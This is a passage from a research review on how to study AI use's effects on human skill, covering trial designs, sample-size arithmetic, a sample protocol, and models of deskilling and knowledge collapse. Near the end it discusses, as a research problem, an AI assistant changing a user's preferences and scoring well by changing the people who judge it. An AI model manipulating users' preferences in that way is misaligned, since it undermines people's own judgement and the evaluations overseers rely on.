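Recruitment narrows the sample further. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks. Of the 7,900 people they screened, 2,895 were willing to stop for $40 a week. The findings therefore apply to people who would give up AI for a fairly small payment, and the effect on everyone else could be larger or smaller.

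Fan wants researchers to measure starting skill with an unaided test instead of inferring it from other data. Grades would be a poor substitute because they may reflect coursework done with AI. Trattner advises trying out the questions first, because a test that half the group finds trivial can't show whether those people improve.

Most participants will have used AI before the baseline. According to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, between 64 and 90 percent of Estonian students were already using tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork when the country introduced its own learning app. A baseline taken now reflects any effect those tools have had on people's skills, so the study can estimate only the effect of further use.

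Asking people when they started using AI is still worthwhile. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the time they usually spent on it each day made no detectable difference.

### Sources of difference in AI use

To estimate the effects of AI use, researchers need some people to use AI differently from others for reasons unrelated to their ability or motivation.

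| Source of the difference | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random access | Effect of being allowed to use AI | People without access find a way to use it, and some people with access don't |
| Randomised encouragement | Effect of the encouragement and, with more assumptions, of the extra use it causes | A small change in use requires a very large sample |
| Random form of help | Effect of one design compared with another | Doesn't show whether either is better than no AI |
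| Paying users to stop | Effect of going without AI on people willing to do so | Excludes people who most want to keep it |
| Staggered rollout | Effect of getting access earlier | The comparison weakens once everyone has access |
| Outage or ban | Effect of suddenly losing a tool | Usually short, and people may switch to another tool |

Contractor and Reyes kept AI use close to zero in their control group by having proctors watch the group for one session, which nobody could do for years. A longer study can use randomised encouragement, in which everyone is free to use AI but a randomly chosen group also gets something that makes use more likely, such as a free account or reminders. Researchers can then estimate the effect of use as Contractor and Reyes did, by dividing the difference in test scores between the groups by the difference in use.

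Suppose encouragement raises regular use from 50 to 70 percent, and the encouraged group scores 1 point lower on an unaided test. The estimated effect of regular use is −1 / 0.20 = −5 points. This estimate applies only to people who became regular users because of the encouragement. The calculation assumes that encouragement affects scores only through AI use, so a training session that also taught study skills would violate that assumption.

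The simpler comparison, called intention-to-treat, is between everyone who received an offer and everyone who didn't, however much they used what they were offered. OpenAI used it in a trial with more than 300 college students, some of whom were offered ChatGPT's "study mode", which guides students through a problem. Those offered study mode scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics than students who used ordinary online resources, but not detectably higher in neuroscience.

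Offering people access to AI can change their use of it much less than the offer's designers hope. All Estonian upper secondary students could use the new learning app from late January 2026, but by March only 7,700 of about 20,000 had activated an account, and just under half of those used it each week.

**Staggered rollouts.** In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) had instructors design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly assigned each class to get its tools immediately or a term later. Compared with earlier terms of the same courses, proctored exam scores improved by 0.32 standard deviations more in classes with the tools than in classes without them (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Participants accept a trial more easily when everyone eventually gets the tools. But every control instructor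 introduced them the next time they taught, so the trial could compare classes with and without the tools for only one term. Comparing three years of use with none would require the control group to wait three years.

Companies also stagger rollouts for their own reasons. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied Change.org, which gave users in the US, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. The researchers knew who had access but couldn't reliably tell who used the tool, so they estimated the effect of access. They calculated that AI had generated over half the petitions written by people with access. If the tool affected only those petitions, its effect on them was up to twice the average effect of access.

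A ban affects everyone at once, so keen and reluctant users don't sort themselves into different groups. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 by comparing software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal. It used the public activity of 88,022 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent.

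Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier study of the same ban compared output in the four days before it with the four days after and found no significant overall effect. Bonabi and colleagues followed developers for four months and argue that the shorter window missed effects that take time to appear. They also tested whether developers had evaded the ban or switched to other AI tools, and concluded that neither made much difference to the results.

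Using a new programming language suggests learning, but developers may do it with an AI's help, so it doesn't measure unassisted capability. A national holiday or another event in Italy could also have affected all the Italian developers at once, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. Researchers would learn even less about lasting change from an outage of a few hours, which would mainly show how much the tool contributes at the time.

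For a study lasting years, the most practical choice is to randomise which form of AI help each person gets. Nobody has to go without AI, and a school could keep two versions of an assistant running for the whole study.

### Logging use with consent

People's accounts of their own AI use are unreliable. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, some participants gave up AI for two weeks. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they reported using it much less than the control group did, but records from participants who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference. Wu and colleagues also found self-reports that disagreed with usage logs.

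Logs need careful interpretation too, as Fan found in two failed pilots. In the first, she used only the main verb at the start of each of 2,644 work task descriptions to sort the tasks by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering to creating. Two people who coded 100 of the full descriptions agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the verb method agreed with people only moderately (0.49). A verb such as "prepare" can refer to different kinds of thinking, since people prepare both sandwiches and legal arguments. The bridge study would therefore use a classifier that reads the full text, check it against human coders and account for its remaining uncertainty in the results.

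In the second pilot, Fan reanalysed a public dataset containing the chatbot conversations and grades of 181 university students. The students scored much higher on assignments, for which they could use AI, than on supervised exams without it. Fan could not attribute the gap to AI because the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes. The dataset was also too small to usefully compare students who used AI in different ways. She concluded that tests taken without AI must cover the same topics as the conversations, and that researchers should calculate the sample size they need before they start.

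When researchers randomise the form of help (Z), they also need to see variation in what students do (A) within each version. If the classifier codes every conversation with the hint version the same way, it is detecting the version rather than the student's behaviour.

A database that links students' conversations to their test results could become a tool for surveillance. Fan would let students opt out without academic penalty. Researchers would control the data and keep it from teachers who grade the students and from anyone handling discipline. They would limit how long they keep it, allow audits of the classifier's labels, and never use the labels for high-stakes decisions about an individual. They would also test, with a large enough sample, whether the classifier makes more mistakes about multilingual students or students with disabilities. Fan says students and teachers should help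 design the study, and acknowledges that they had no part in her proposal.

Refusals to share data can bias the results. In Li and colleagues' university trial, on average 79 percent of students in a class agreed to share their individual scores, but in a quarter of classes 60 percent or fewer did. Only students in classes with the AI tools had to agree, so refusals removed scores only from those classes. Instructors also supplied averages for whole classes, and an analysis of these showed a gain of 0.26 SD, so selective consent probably doesn't explain most of the result.

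### Repeated tests and changing questions

People get better at a test by taking it. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people who never asked for AI help still improved substantially between the first and last unaided phases. If practice helps both groups equally, it cancels out when researchers compare them. But it can still hide deskilling, because a worker who loses 5 points of skill and gains 5 from familiarity with the test gets the same score. Trattner recommends preparing several matched sets of questions and giving them to different people in different orders.

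Statistical corrections are a poor substitute for a design that measures the practice effect. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) cite Hoffman and colleagues, who simulated studies that track ability with age. Analyses that ignored differences between people born at different times produced false practice effects, while flexible corrections for practice made it much harder to detect real change with age.

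Regular tests may also preserve the skill being studied. A doctor who reads scans unaided every six months gets some of the practice that AI has taken away, so the study would underestimate the harm to doctors who never take such tests. Researchers can check for this by randomly assigning a third of each group to take only the first and last tests. If these people score lower at the end than those who took every test, testing raised scores. If the gap is larger among AI users, testing also changed the apparent effect of AI.

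Survey questions can change meaning even if their wording stays the same. People who were asked in 2023 how often they used AI probably thought of chatbots, but the same people may now also count summaries in a search engine. If their answers change without a matching change in their usage logs, they may be interpreting the question differently.

Suh and colleagues could not compare AI use between 2024 and 2025 because they had reworded the question. They asked about five AI platforms in the first year and thirteen in the second, and they changed the frequency scale. Researchers who have to update a question can ask both versions in one survey to see how the old answers correspond to the new ones.

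### Dropout, new models and controls who use AI

Dropout distorts results most when different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose AI has no effect, and in both groups 20 percent of people score 40 and the rest score 65, for an average of 60. If all the low scorers leave the AI group and nobody leaves the control group, the AI group will average 65 and AI will appear to have raised scores by 5 points.

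Unequal completion rates are the most visible sign. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 86 percent of people assigned to two weeks without AI completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the control group, who gave up AI for one day. Payment may explain the gap, since the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group $5.71.

Equal dropout rates don't guarantee that similar people left, so researchers should also compare the baseline scores of those who stayed and those who left. Suh and colleagues found that 74 percent of the people who missed their one-year follow-up had reported a mental-health condition, against 47 percent of those who answered. They didn't measure problematic use at the start, so they couldn't check whether those who left already had more of it. A school study can recover some of the missing outcomes from public exam results, if students consent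 to this at the start.

A study can also lose whole classes. In the university trial, researchers excluded four class-terms (one class in one term) from their analyses because the instructor changed and six because the curriculum or assessment changed. They excluded another ten from the analysis of learning because students could have used AI in their exams. This last exclusion was sensible but unplanned. A long study should arrange supervised exams before it begins.

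AI companies will almost certainly replace their models during a study that lasts for years. If they do, assisted work in all groups may suddenly improve. Trattner advises researchers to record the model version and keep copies of its instructions and answers. Researchers could also move half the classes in each group, chosen at random, to the new model a term early and measure the difference. Keeping one old model throughout would make the results easier to interpret but less relevant, because by the end nobody else would be using it.

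Controls may also use AI secretly or, if the rules allow it, openly. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI sites in participants' Chrome browsers and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Someone who used a different assistant on a phone would not have been caught unless they admitted it. Even over two weeks, and with a bonus at stake, 19 percent of the people who finished the no-AI condition had broken the rule at least once. In a multi-year study, letting controls use AI and measuring how much they use it is more realistic than banning it.

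### People who refuse to work without AI

Some people won't join a study that might take AI away. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described how this undermined its experiments on programmers' speed. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025 METR began a larger experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for it.

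This time, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

The ten developers who had been in the first experiment took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new recruits took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks missing from the study are those where AI saves the most time.

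An outside reanalysis gives some support to this view. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12 percent speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall. But the estimate covers only tasks that developers agreed to submit, so the effect on the ones they held back is still unknown.

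The time spent on a task had also become harder to measure, because developers worked on other things while an AI agent ran. In February 2026 METR said it was changing the design. It was considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers could not choose. Another option was to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise.

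A study of skills can avoid much of this difficulty because people only have to give up AI during a test. A paid one-hour test every six months demands far less than doing half of one's work without AI. Some people may still refuse, so researchers should record who declines each test and compare those people's earlier scores and AI use with everyone else's.

### How many people the study needs

By convention, researchers plan for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means that if the true effect is as large as they assume, the study has an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant result. For two equal groups,

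people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. An effect of 0.4 SD needs about 100 people per group. An effect of 0.1 SD needs about 1,570, because dividing the effect by 4 multiplies the sample by 16. Fan recommends planning for 0.1 to 0.2 SD, since people's use varies in ordinary life and classifiers make mistakes, both of which weaken the measured effect.

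Assigning whole classes requires more people, because students in the same class share a teacher and tend to score alike. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With m students per class, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, so the study needs 1,570 × 2.2 = 3,454 people per group. If 40 percent drop out, the study has to recruit 3,454 / 0.6, or about 5,760 people per group. That much dropout is plausible over several years, since Zhao and colleagues lost 20 percent in three weeks and Suh and colleagues lost 23 percent in a year.

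The last step is correct if whole classes leave. If 10 students leave every class of 25 instead, the remaining classes of 15 have a factor of only 1.7, and about 4,450 recruits per group would be enough.

Assigning students by class rather than individually can make a trial much less precise. The university trial had exam results for 4,768 students in its experimental terms, but the standard error of its main estimate was 0.13 SD. A simple trial that assigned students individually could have achieved the same standard error with about 240 students.

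Assigning whole schools would require even more students. Estonia's programme has 154 schools with about 130 students each, or about 20,000 students in total. At the same intraclass correlation, detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would take about 11,700 students per group, or 23,400 for two groups. Adjusting for scores on a good baseline test can reduce the sample needed considerably. In a trial that assigns individuals, it roughly halves the sample if baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.7.

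All these figures are for the effect of being assigned to the AI group. Suppose regular AI use changes skill by 0.1 SD, but 90 percent of the AI group and 60 percent of the controls use it regularly. The groups will differ by only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 SD, and detecting that requires about 17,400 people per group, before allowing for dropout and the grouping of people in classes.

Showing that any effect is too small to worry about requires a separate sample size calculation. Trattner recommends an equivalence test for this. With limits of −0.1 and 0.1 SD, a study passes if the 90 percent confidence interval for the effect falls entirely between them. If the true effect is zero, the study needs about 1,710 people per group for an 80 percent chance of passing. The same allowances for classes and dropout raise this to about 6,280.

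### A sample protocol

This protocol compares two assistants because few students would go without AI for two years. It has enough participants to detect a difference of 0.1 SD or to show that any difference is smaller.

| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | After two years, do students whose assistant gives full answers have less mathematical skill than students whose assistant comments on their own attempts? |
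| People | 504 classes of about 25 students, aged 15 or 16 at the start |
| Assignment | Chance gives half the classes in each school one assistant and half the other. Both run on the same model, and students may also use other AI |
| Baseline | A supervised one-hour test without AI, and questions about earlier AI use |
| Logs | Students who consent share their conversations, under Fan's safeguards. Everyone reports use of other AI |
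| Later tests | Supervised tests without AI at 6, 12, 24 and 36 months, on topics taught at least a month earlier and on new kinds of problem. A random third of students skip the tests at 6 and 12 months |
| Main outcome | Total score at 24 months. The 36-month test shows whether any difference lasts after students can choose either assistant |
| Model updates | Record every version, and update both assistants on the same day |
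| Dropout | Pay both groups equally for each test, and use public exam results for students who leave |
| Analysis | Compare all students as assigned, adjust for baseline scores and allow for classes. Publish the plan before the study begins |

The result is the average score with full answers minus the average score with comments on attempts, in standard deviations.

| Result at 24 months | Conclusion |
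|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval entirely below 0 | Full answers cause harm relative to comments. This is deskilling if students also fell below their own baseline on equally hard questions, and otherwise foregone learning |
| 95% confidence interval entirely above 0 | Full answers bring a benefit relative to comments |
| 90% confidence interval entirely between −0.1 and 0.1 | No effect large enough to matter |
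| None of these | Unresolved |

The logs can strengthen or weaken each conclusion. If AI use harms students, Fan would expect them to do worse unaided the more of the writing and checking they leave to the AI. This pattern should appear at several schools and remain after adjusting for earlier ability. If AI use benefits students, she would expect those who keep doing the thinking to do at least as well unaided while saving time. She considers a mixture most likely, with effects that depend on the person and the task. A finding of no effect would mean little if the logs showed that students had used both assistants in the same way, or had done most of their homework with another AI.

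## Modelling how effects build up between people and AI

Chatbots are too new for any study to have tested people's unaided skills over ten years of use. To forecast effects over such long periods, researchers write down assumptions about how people gain and lose skill, then calculate what follows. Such a model can show whether a small effect fades or builds up, and which missing measurement would change the forecast most. It can't show that the assumed effects exist, because if a researcher assumes that delegating work erodes skill, the equations will produce erosion.

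Some researchers also model AI changing what people want, but models of skill and knowledge are easier to check against tests.

### One person's skill

Let s be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and u the share of their work that they do unaided. Suppose that each month

next s = s + a·u·(1 − s) − d·(1 − u)·s

The first change is learning, which depends on how much the person practises and how much they still have to learn. The second is forgetting, which depends on how much they delegate and how much skill they have to lose. The rates a and d set the speed of each. Skill stops changing when the two balance, at

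s = a·u / (a·u + d·(1 − u))

With invented rates of a = 0.10 and d = 0.05, the skill of someone who does half the work unaided settles at 0.67, and the skill of someone who does a fifth of it unaided settles at 0.33. Starting skill doesn't affect these levels, so doing half the work unaided raises a beginner's skill to 0.67 and lowers an expert's to the same level.

Suppose someone whose skill has settled at 0.67 starts delegating more, and u drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Their skill falls to 0.61 after three months and 0.49 after a year, and eventually settles at 0.33. A three-month study would detect about a sixth of the eventual loss.

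So far u has stayed fixed, but less skilled people may delegate more. If u equals s, the equation becomes

next s = s + (a − d)·s·(1 − s)

The model no longer has a stable middle level. Skill that starts between 0 and 1 rises towards 1 if a exceeds d and falls towards 0 if d exceeds a. A tiny change in either rate can therefore reverse the long-run result, though skill would change slowly. If a is 0.051 and d is 0.050, for example, skill takes about 34 years to rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

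In this version everyone moves in the same direction. People can part ways if delegation responds more steeply to skill, for example if

u = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

A person with a skill of 0.25 then does 10 percent of the work unaided, and a person with 0.75 does 90 percent. With the original rates, skill rises towards 1 if it starts above one third and falls towards 0 if it starts below. That threshold is a tipping point, because a small change in skill that crosses it changes where a person ends up. Researchers also use the term for a change in conditions that removes a stable level.

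*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) has a similar result for people who delegate based on whether they currently do better with AI or without it. Small differences at the start can lead to different long-run outcomes, and AI can improve performance at first but later leave it lower than it would have been without AI. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), the split in long-run outcomes disappears if people keep practising enough while working with AI.

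### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, add someone who decides how much AI a worker uses. This decision-maker wants the most output over time, but counts future output for less than present output. If v is the share of work done with AI (so v = 1 − u), S the worker's skill and S_max their potential, then

change in S per year = κ·(1 − v)·(S_max − S) − κ·v·S

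This is the invented model with the same rate, κ, for learning and forgetting. Skill settles at S_max·(1 − v), so a worker who uses AI for half the work ends at half their potential. Output is

(1 − v)·S + (α + β·S − γ·v)·v

The first part is the worker's own contribution. In the second part, α is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, β is how much the AI's contribution depends on the user's skill, and γ reduces the gains as the AI takes on harder tasks. Filling in report templates has a high α and a low β. Advising a client on strategy has a low α and a high β, because an experienced consultant knows what to ask.

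A decision-maker who foresees all the lost skill may still adopt AI. In one example, Caosun and Aral set κ at 0.3, β, γ and the worker's potential at 1, and the yearly discount on future output at 0.1. If α is also 1, the best choice is to use AI for an eighth of the work. Output jumps from 1 to 1.11, then declines as skill erodes. It falls below 1 after about seven years and settles at 0.98. The choice is rational because the early gains outweigh the later loss. However, a company that tracked output for only five years would miss the loss.

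The paper uses "augmentation trap" only for cases where the worker's whole career, judged by the worker's own priorities, is worse than it would have been without AI. Workers with perfect foresight who choose their own AI use can't fall into the trap, because they could have refused AI. They can fall into it only if someone who cares less about their later skill decides for them. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 0.26, and the worker's skill settles at 0.75. A worker planning for ten years would choose 0.14 and settle at 0.86. The worker is in the trap only if the harm from such a gap outweighs the early gains from AI. Real workers lack perfect foresight, so some could also fall into the trap through their own choices.

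If β is well below 1, AI helps the least skilled most, so they use it most and lose skill fastest. In an example where every worker has a potential of 5, those who start with skill below about 1.67 end at zero, and those who start above it reach 5. A more impatient manager raises the threshold. The workers who end at zero can still learn. If they stopped using AI, they would regain half their potential in about seven years at this example's learning rate, but at each moment using AI gives a better return.

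Caosun and Aral's results depend on the assumption that using AI always reduces the growth of skill. They acknowledge that this leaves out AI that teaches, and new skills people gain from working with it. Their model can show when a loss of skill is worth accepting, but not whether a particular assistant causes one. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) also models people of differing skill who choose how much effort to put in when AI helps them.

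### Knowledge collapse

A worker who stops learning may also stop adding to what other people know. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this effect on a community. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the case, such as the patient's symptoms. Working through a case produces some of both. But the general knowledge mostly benefits other people, so individuals decide how much effort to make based on what they learn about their own case. Accurate AI advice about the case gives them less reason to make that effort.

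Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge (1 divided by the variance of its estimate), e the effort each person makes, I the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ the general knowledge that a unit of effort adds. The world also changes, which makes old knowledge less accurate by an amount Σ². Then

next X = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (X + λ·I·e))

Suppose X is 4, effort adds 1 and Σ² is 0.05. The next X is 1 / (0.05 + 1/5) = 4, so knowledge holds steady. If AI halves people's effort, effort adds only 0.5 and the next X is 1 / (0.05 + 1/4.5) = 3.67. If effort stayed at that level, X would settle at about 2.9. But case knowledge is less useful to people who understand less in general, so effort falls further.

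Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1 percent.

- If ε is below 4, more accurate AI lowers general knowledge, but the community settles at a positive level from any positive start.
- If ε is above 4 and the AI is only moderately accurate, there are two stable outcomes, a high level of knowledge and none. A threshold between them decides which one a community reaches.
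- If ε is above 4 and the AI's accuracy passes a critical value, the high level disappears and knowledge declines to zero from any start.

In the last case, the long-run outcome drops suddenly from a positive level to zero, although the decline itself would take many generations of learners.

Across these cases, people's long-run welfare eventually falls as AI advice becomes more accurate, typically after rising at first. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, complain that popular summaries presented this conditional result as a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical. They consider limiting the accuracy of AI advice, and also find that better pooling of human knowledge always raises welfare. Kallel and El Louadi prefer better pooling, since no developer wants to make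 its own product worse.

Complete collapse requires two strong assumptions. One is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already false. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures are available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension of their model, where general knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. More accurate AI advice still lowers general knowledge in the extension if the AI's own contribution to it stays the same. In practice, the advice and the contribution are likely to improve together, so general knowledge could rise or fall.

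The other assumption is that knowledge of a specific case is useless to someone without general knowledge. This is reasonable for a doctor who has a list of symptoms and no idea what causes them, but doubtful when one AI answer supplies both the explanation and the treatment.

### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Jolakoski and colleagues model broad mental abilities rather than skill at a job. Fluid intelligence (F) is the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallised intelligence (C) is knowledge and skill acquired through experience. Without AI,

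change in F per year = 8.37 − 0.244·F + 0.125·C

change in C per year = 2.13 − 0.155·C + 0.161·F

Each ability supports the other, and the negative terms stop both from growing forever. They settle at F = 87.7 and C = 104.5 on an IQ-style scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The team chose the numbers to resemble normal ageing and did not fit them to a group of people.

AI then changes the four coefficients that multiply F and C:

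new coefficient = old coefficient + ω·H, where H = R⁴ / (R⁴ + 1)

R is machine capability divided by human capability, and ω is the largest change that AI could make to that coefficient. Benchmark scores from 2025 give an R of 0.54 and an H of 0.08, but H reaches 0.5 when machines match people (R = 1). Machine capability quickly reaches a ceiling that depends partly on human capability and partly on M₀, an amount independent of human capability.

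Suppose AI holds back fluid reasoning by strengthening the −0.244 term by up to a fraction n. Suppose it also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge by raising the 0.161 term by up to a fraction p. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

| Condition | Outcome | Change in F and C when n = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| p below n | Both abilities decline | −5.8 and −4.1 (p = 0.25) |
| p between n and 1.89n | Reasoning declines, knowledge grows | −2.1 and +3.4 (p = 0.70) |
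| p above 1.89n | Both grow (augmentation) | +2.3 and +12.2 (p = 1.20) |

AI that directly impairs reasoning can therefore still leave people better at it, if they gain enough knowledge to compensate.

A tipping point can appear if AI instead weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. With the maximum weakening set at 1.5 times the original contribution, both abilities decline smoothly as M₀ rises to 11.98. At that point, the stable steady state meets an unstable one and both disappear, and beyond it no steady state with positive knowledge remains. The decline reinforces itself because R measures machines relative to people, so R rises as people's abilities fall, and AI then affects them more. If the maximum weakening is below about 1.23 times the original contribution, the tipping point doesn't occur in the range the team examined.

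The model can also produce cycles, but only if AI both reverses one of the links, so that more knowledge makes reasoning worse, and removes the force that steadies reasoning. Better reasoning then builds knowledge, more knowledge weakens reasoning, weaker reasoning lets knowledge decline, and reasoning recovers. Each cycle takes 31.5 years, with reasoning (F) ranging from 8.6 to 42.6. Even at its best, the population reasons almost four standard deviations below today's average, so this isn't a believable forecast. A search limited to scores between 40 and 140 and to smaller AI effects found no cycles, and the team presents them only as a possibility that the model's structure allows.

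All these outcomes depend on values of ω that the researchers chose. The part of the model without AI is also uncertain. The constant 2.13 supplies 13 percent of what maintains C, but other shares would fit the same ageing pattern. If the share were zero, a weakening of 0.89 times the original contribution would be enough for a tipping point. If it were 30 percent, the weakening would have to be 1.87 times the original contribution.

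### What data could supply

| Parameter | Existing evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How fast unused skill fades (d, κ) | Studies of people who stop practising | Rates for experienced people who use AI for part of their work |
| How fast practice builds skill (a) | Trials with unaided tests | Trials longer than a few months |
| How skill affects delegation (u) | Usage logs | Logs linked to repeated unaided tests |
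| How much AI helps people of different skill (α, β) | Trials comparing such people | Whether the values change as AI improves and users pay less attention |
| How sharply effort falls (ε) | Activity on public question-and-answer sites | Effort people make in private, over years |
| Effect of AI on intelligence (ω) | None over several years | Repeated tests of people with randomly assigned AI use |

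The rate of forgetting is the easiest to estimate. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) fits a forgetting curve to a meta-analysis of 189 data points from 53 studies. Half of the eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. The value of κ that Caosun and Aral use in most of their examples implies a half-life of 2.3 years, about 18 times as long as the 48 days for cognitive skills.

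The difference changes their results substantially. In the illustration with β = 1, adopting AI is rational but harmful in the long run when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. With a half-life of 48 days, that range shrinks to between 0.98 and 1.02, because a decision-maker experiences the harm from lost skill almost at once. An expert's judgement may fade much more slowly than the skills in those studies, so the wider range could still be right for some jobs. Determining which range applies to a given job requires measuring how fast its skills fade.

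*The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimates rates of skill loss in four fields from observed declines, including those in the Turkish mathematics trial and the Polish colonoscopy study. The highest rate is about 25 times the lowest. The paper fits each rate to a single observed decline, so the close match between the model and the data does not test the model. The paper also treats the Turkish students' shortfall as deskilling, although they may have learned less rather than lost skills they already had.

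How skill affects delegation matters more, because it determines whether skill losses reinforce themselves. The evidence is mixed. In the fraction experiments, the people who declined to use the assistant were probably among the most able, but in the Chinese schools, the strongest third of students tended to start using AI earlier.

No one has measured ε. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that received AI assistants at different times, and counting public contributions such as shared code and documentation. They warn that this would capture only the short-run response of visible contributions. An estimate also couldn't be compared directly with the critical value of 4, because they define elasticity as the response of effort to the accuracy of AI, while the critical value refers to the response of effort to its reward.

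The same problem affects the best-known evidence for the mechanism. Kallel and El Louadi cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The drop could mean that programmers are learning and sharing less, or that they have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company documents.

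### Telling smooth decline from a tipping point

A falling average doesn't show whether skill will fall to zero or level off, because both paths can begin with the same gentle decline. In the invented model, two people start with a skill of 0.30. One delegates according to the steep rule, and the other always does 14 percent of the work unaided. After a year both have fallen to about 0.27, but the first is heading for zero and the second will level off near 0.25.

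If both people worked entirely unaided for two months, their skill would rise to 0.41. Once they had AI again, the second person would drift back towards 0.25, while the first, now above the threshold of one third, would keep improving. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some AI users a period of unaided practice, then letting everyone use AI as they like and retesting them over the next year or two. A benefit that fades would suggest smooth decline, while one that lasts or grows, mainly among people who started near a particular level of skill, would suggest a tipping point. Usage logs would help to rule out the simpler explanation that the practice period persuaded people to avoid AI whatever their skill.

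The retests should allow for a short refresher. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* distinguishes skills a person has lost from skills they temporarily can't retrieve. If an hour's revision restores most of a skill, the person has not passed a point that is hard to return from.

The existing evidence is only suggestive. In the Chinese schools, the gap in exam marks widened for about six months and then levelled off, as it would in a smooth decline. But the average can level off while some students' marks recover and others' keep falling, so the distribution of individual marks would be more informative.

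A system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from disturbances, so slower recovery is another possible warning sign. In the model by Jolakoski and colleagues, recovery time rises from 28 years to 431 as the tipping point approaches, which is far too slow to monitor. They add that the model would first have to include random fluctuations and differences between people. For job skills that fade within weeks, however, an employer could measure how long people take to regain their unaided performance after a long holiday, and whether that time increases each year.

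For shared knowledge, the equivalent of a practice period would be a temporary reward for public contributions in some fields and not others. If contributions stayed high after the reward ended, that would suggest two stable levels. Kallel and El Louadi propose a different sign of collapse, which is that AI advice should get worse as the human knowledge behind it shrinks. Looking for this decline would test their extended account of the process rather than the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which the accuracy of AI advice stays fixed while people lose the general knowledge they need to use it.

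## Deciding which changes are acceptable

A study can show that people have lost the ability to do something unaided, or that they now prefer a chatbot's advice to a friend's, without showing that anyone is worse off. Asking them may not settle the question, because if using the AI has changed what they want, it may also have changed their answer. An AI evaluated on such answers could score well by changing the people who judge it.

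### Preferences that an AI can change

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier preference or her present one. If it has been soothing her worries about her health in the meantime, it has helped produce the preference she now wants it to follow.

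To analyse such cases, they extended the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one step at a time. In the standard model, an AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed formula gives the reward. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible states of the person, which cover anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and mood
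- A, the actions open to the AI
- T, the probability of each next state of the world and the person, given their present states and the AI's action
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each state θ of the person

T describes how the person changes as well as how the world does, so the AI's actions can change θ, the person's preferences. The same event can then have a different score under each θ, and the model doesn't specify which score to use. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single course of action is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have.

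### A two-step example

Suppose a tutoring assistant gives a student either hints or full answers at each of two steps. At first, she values hints at 10 per step and answers at 6. After one step of answers, she values answers at 16 and hints at 2. Hints don't change her values.

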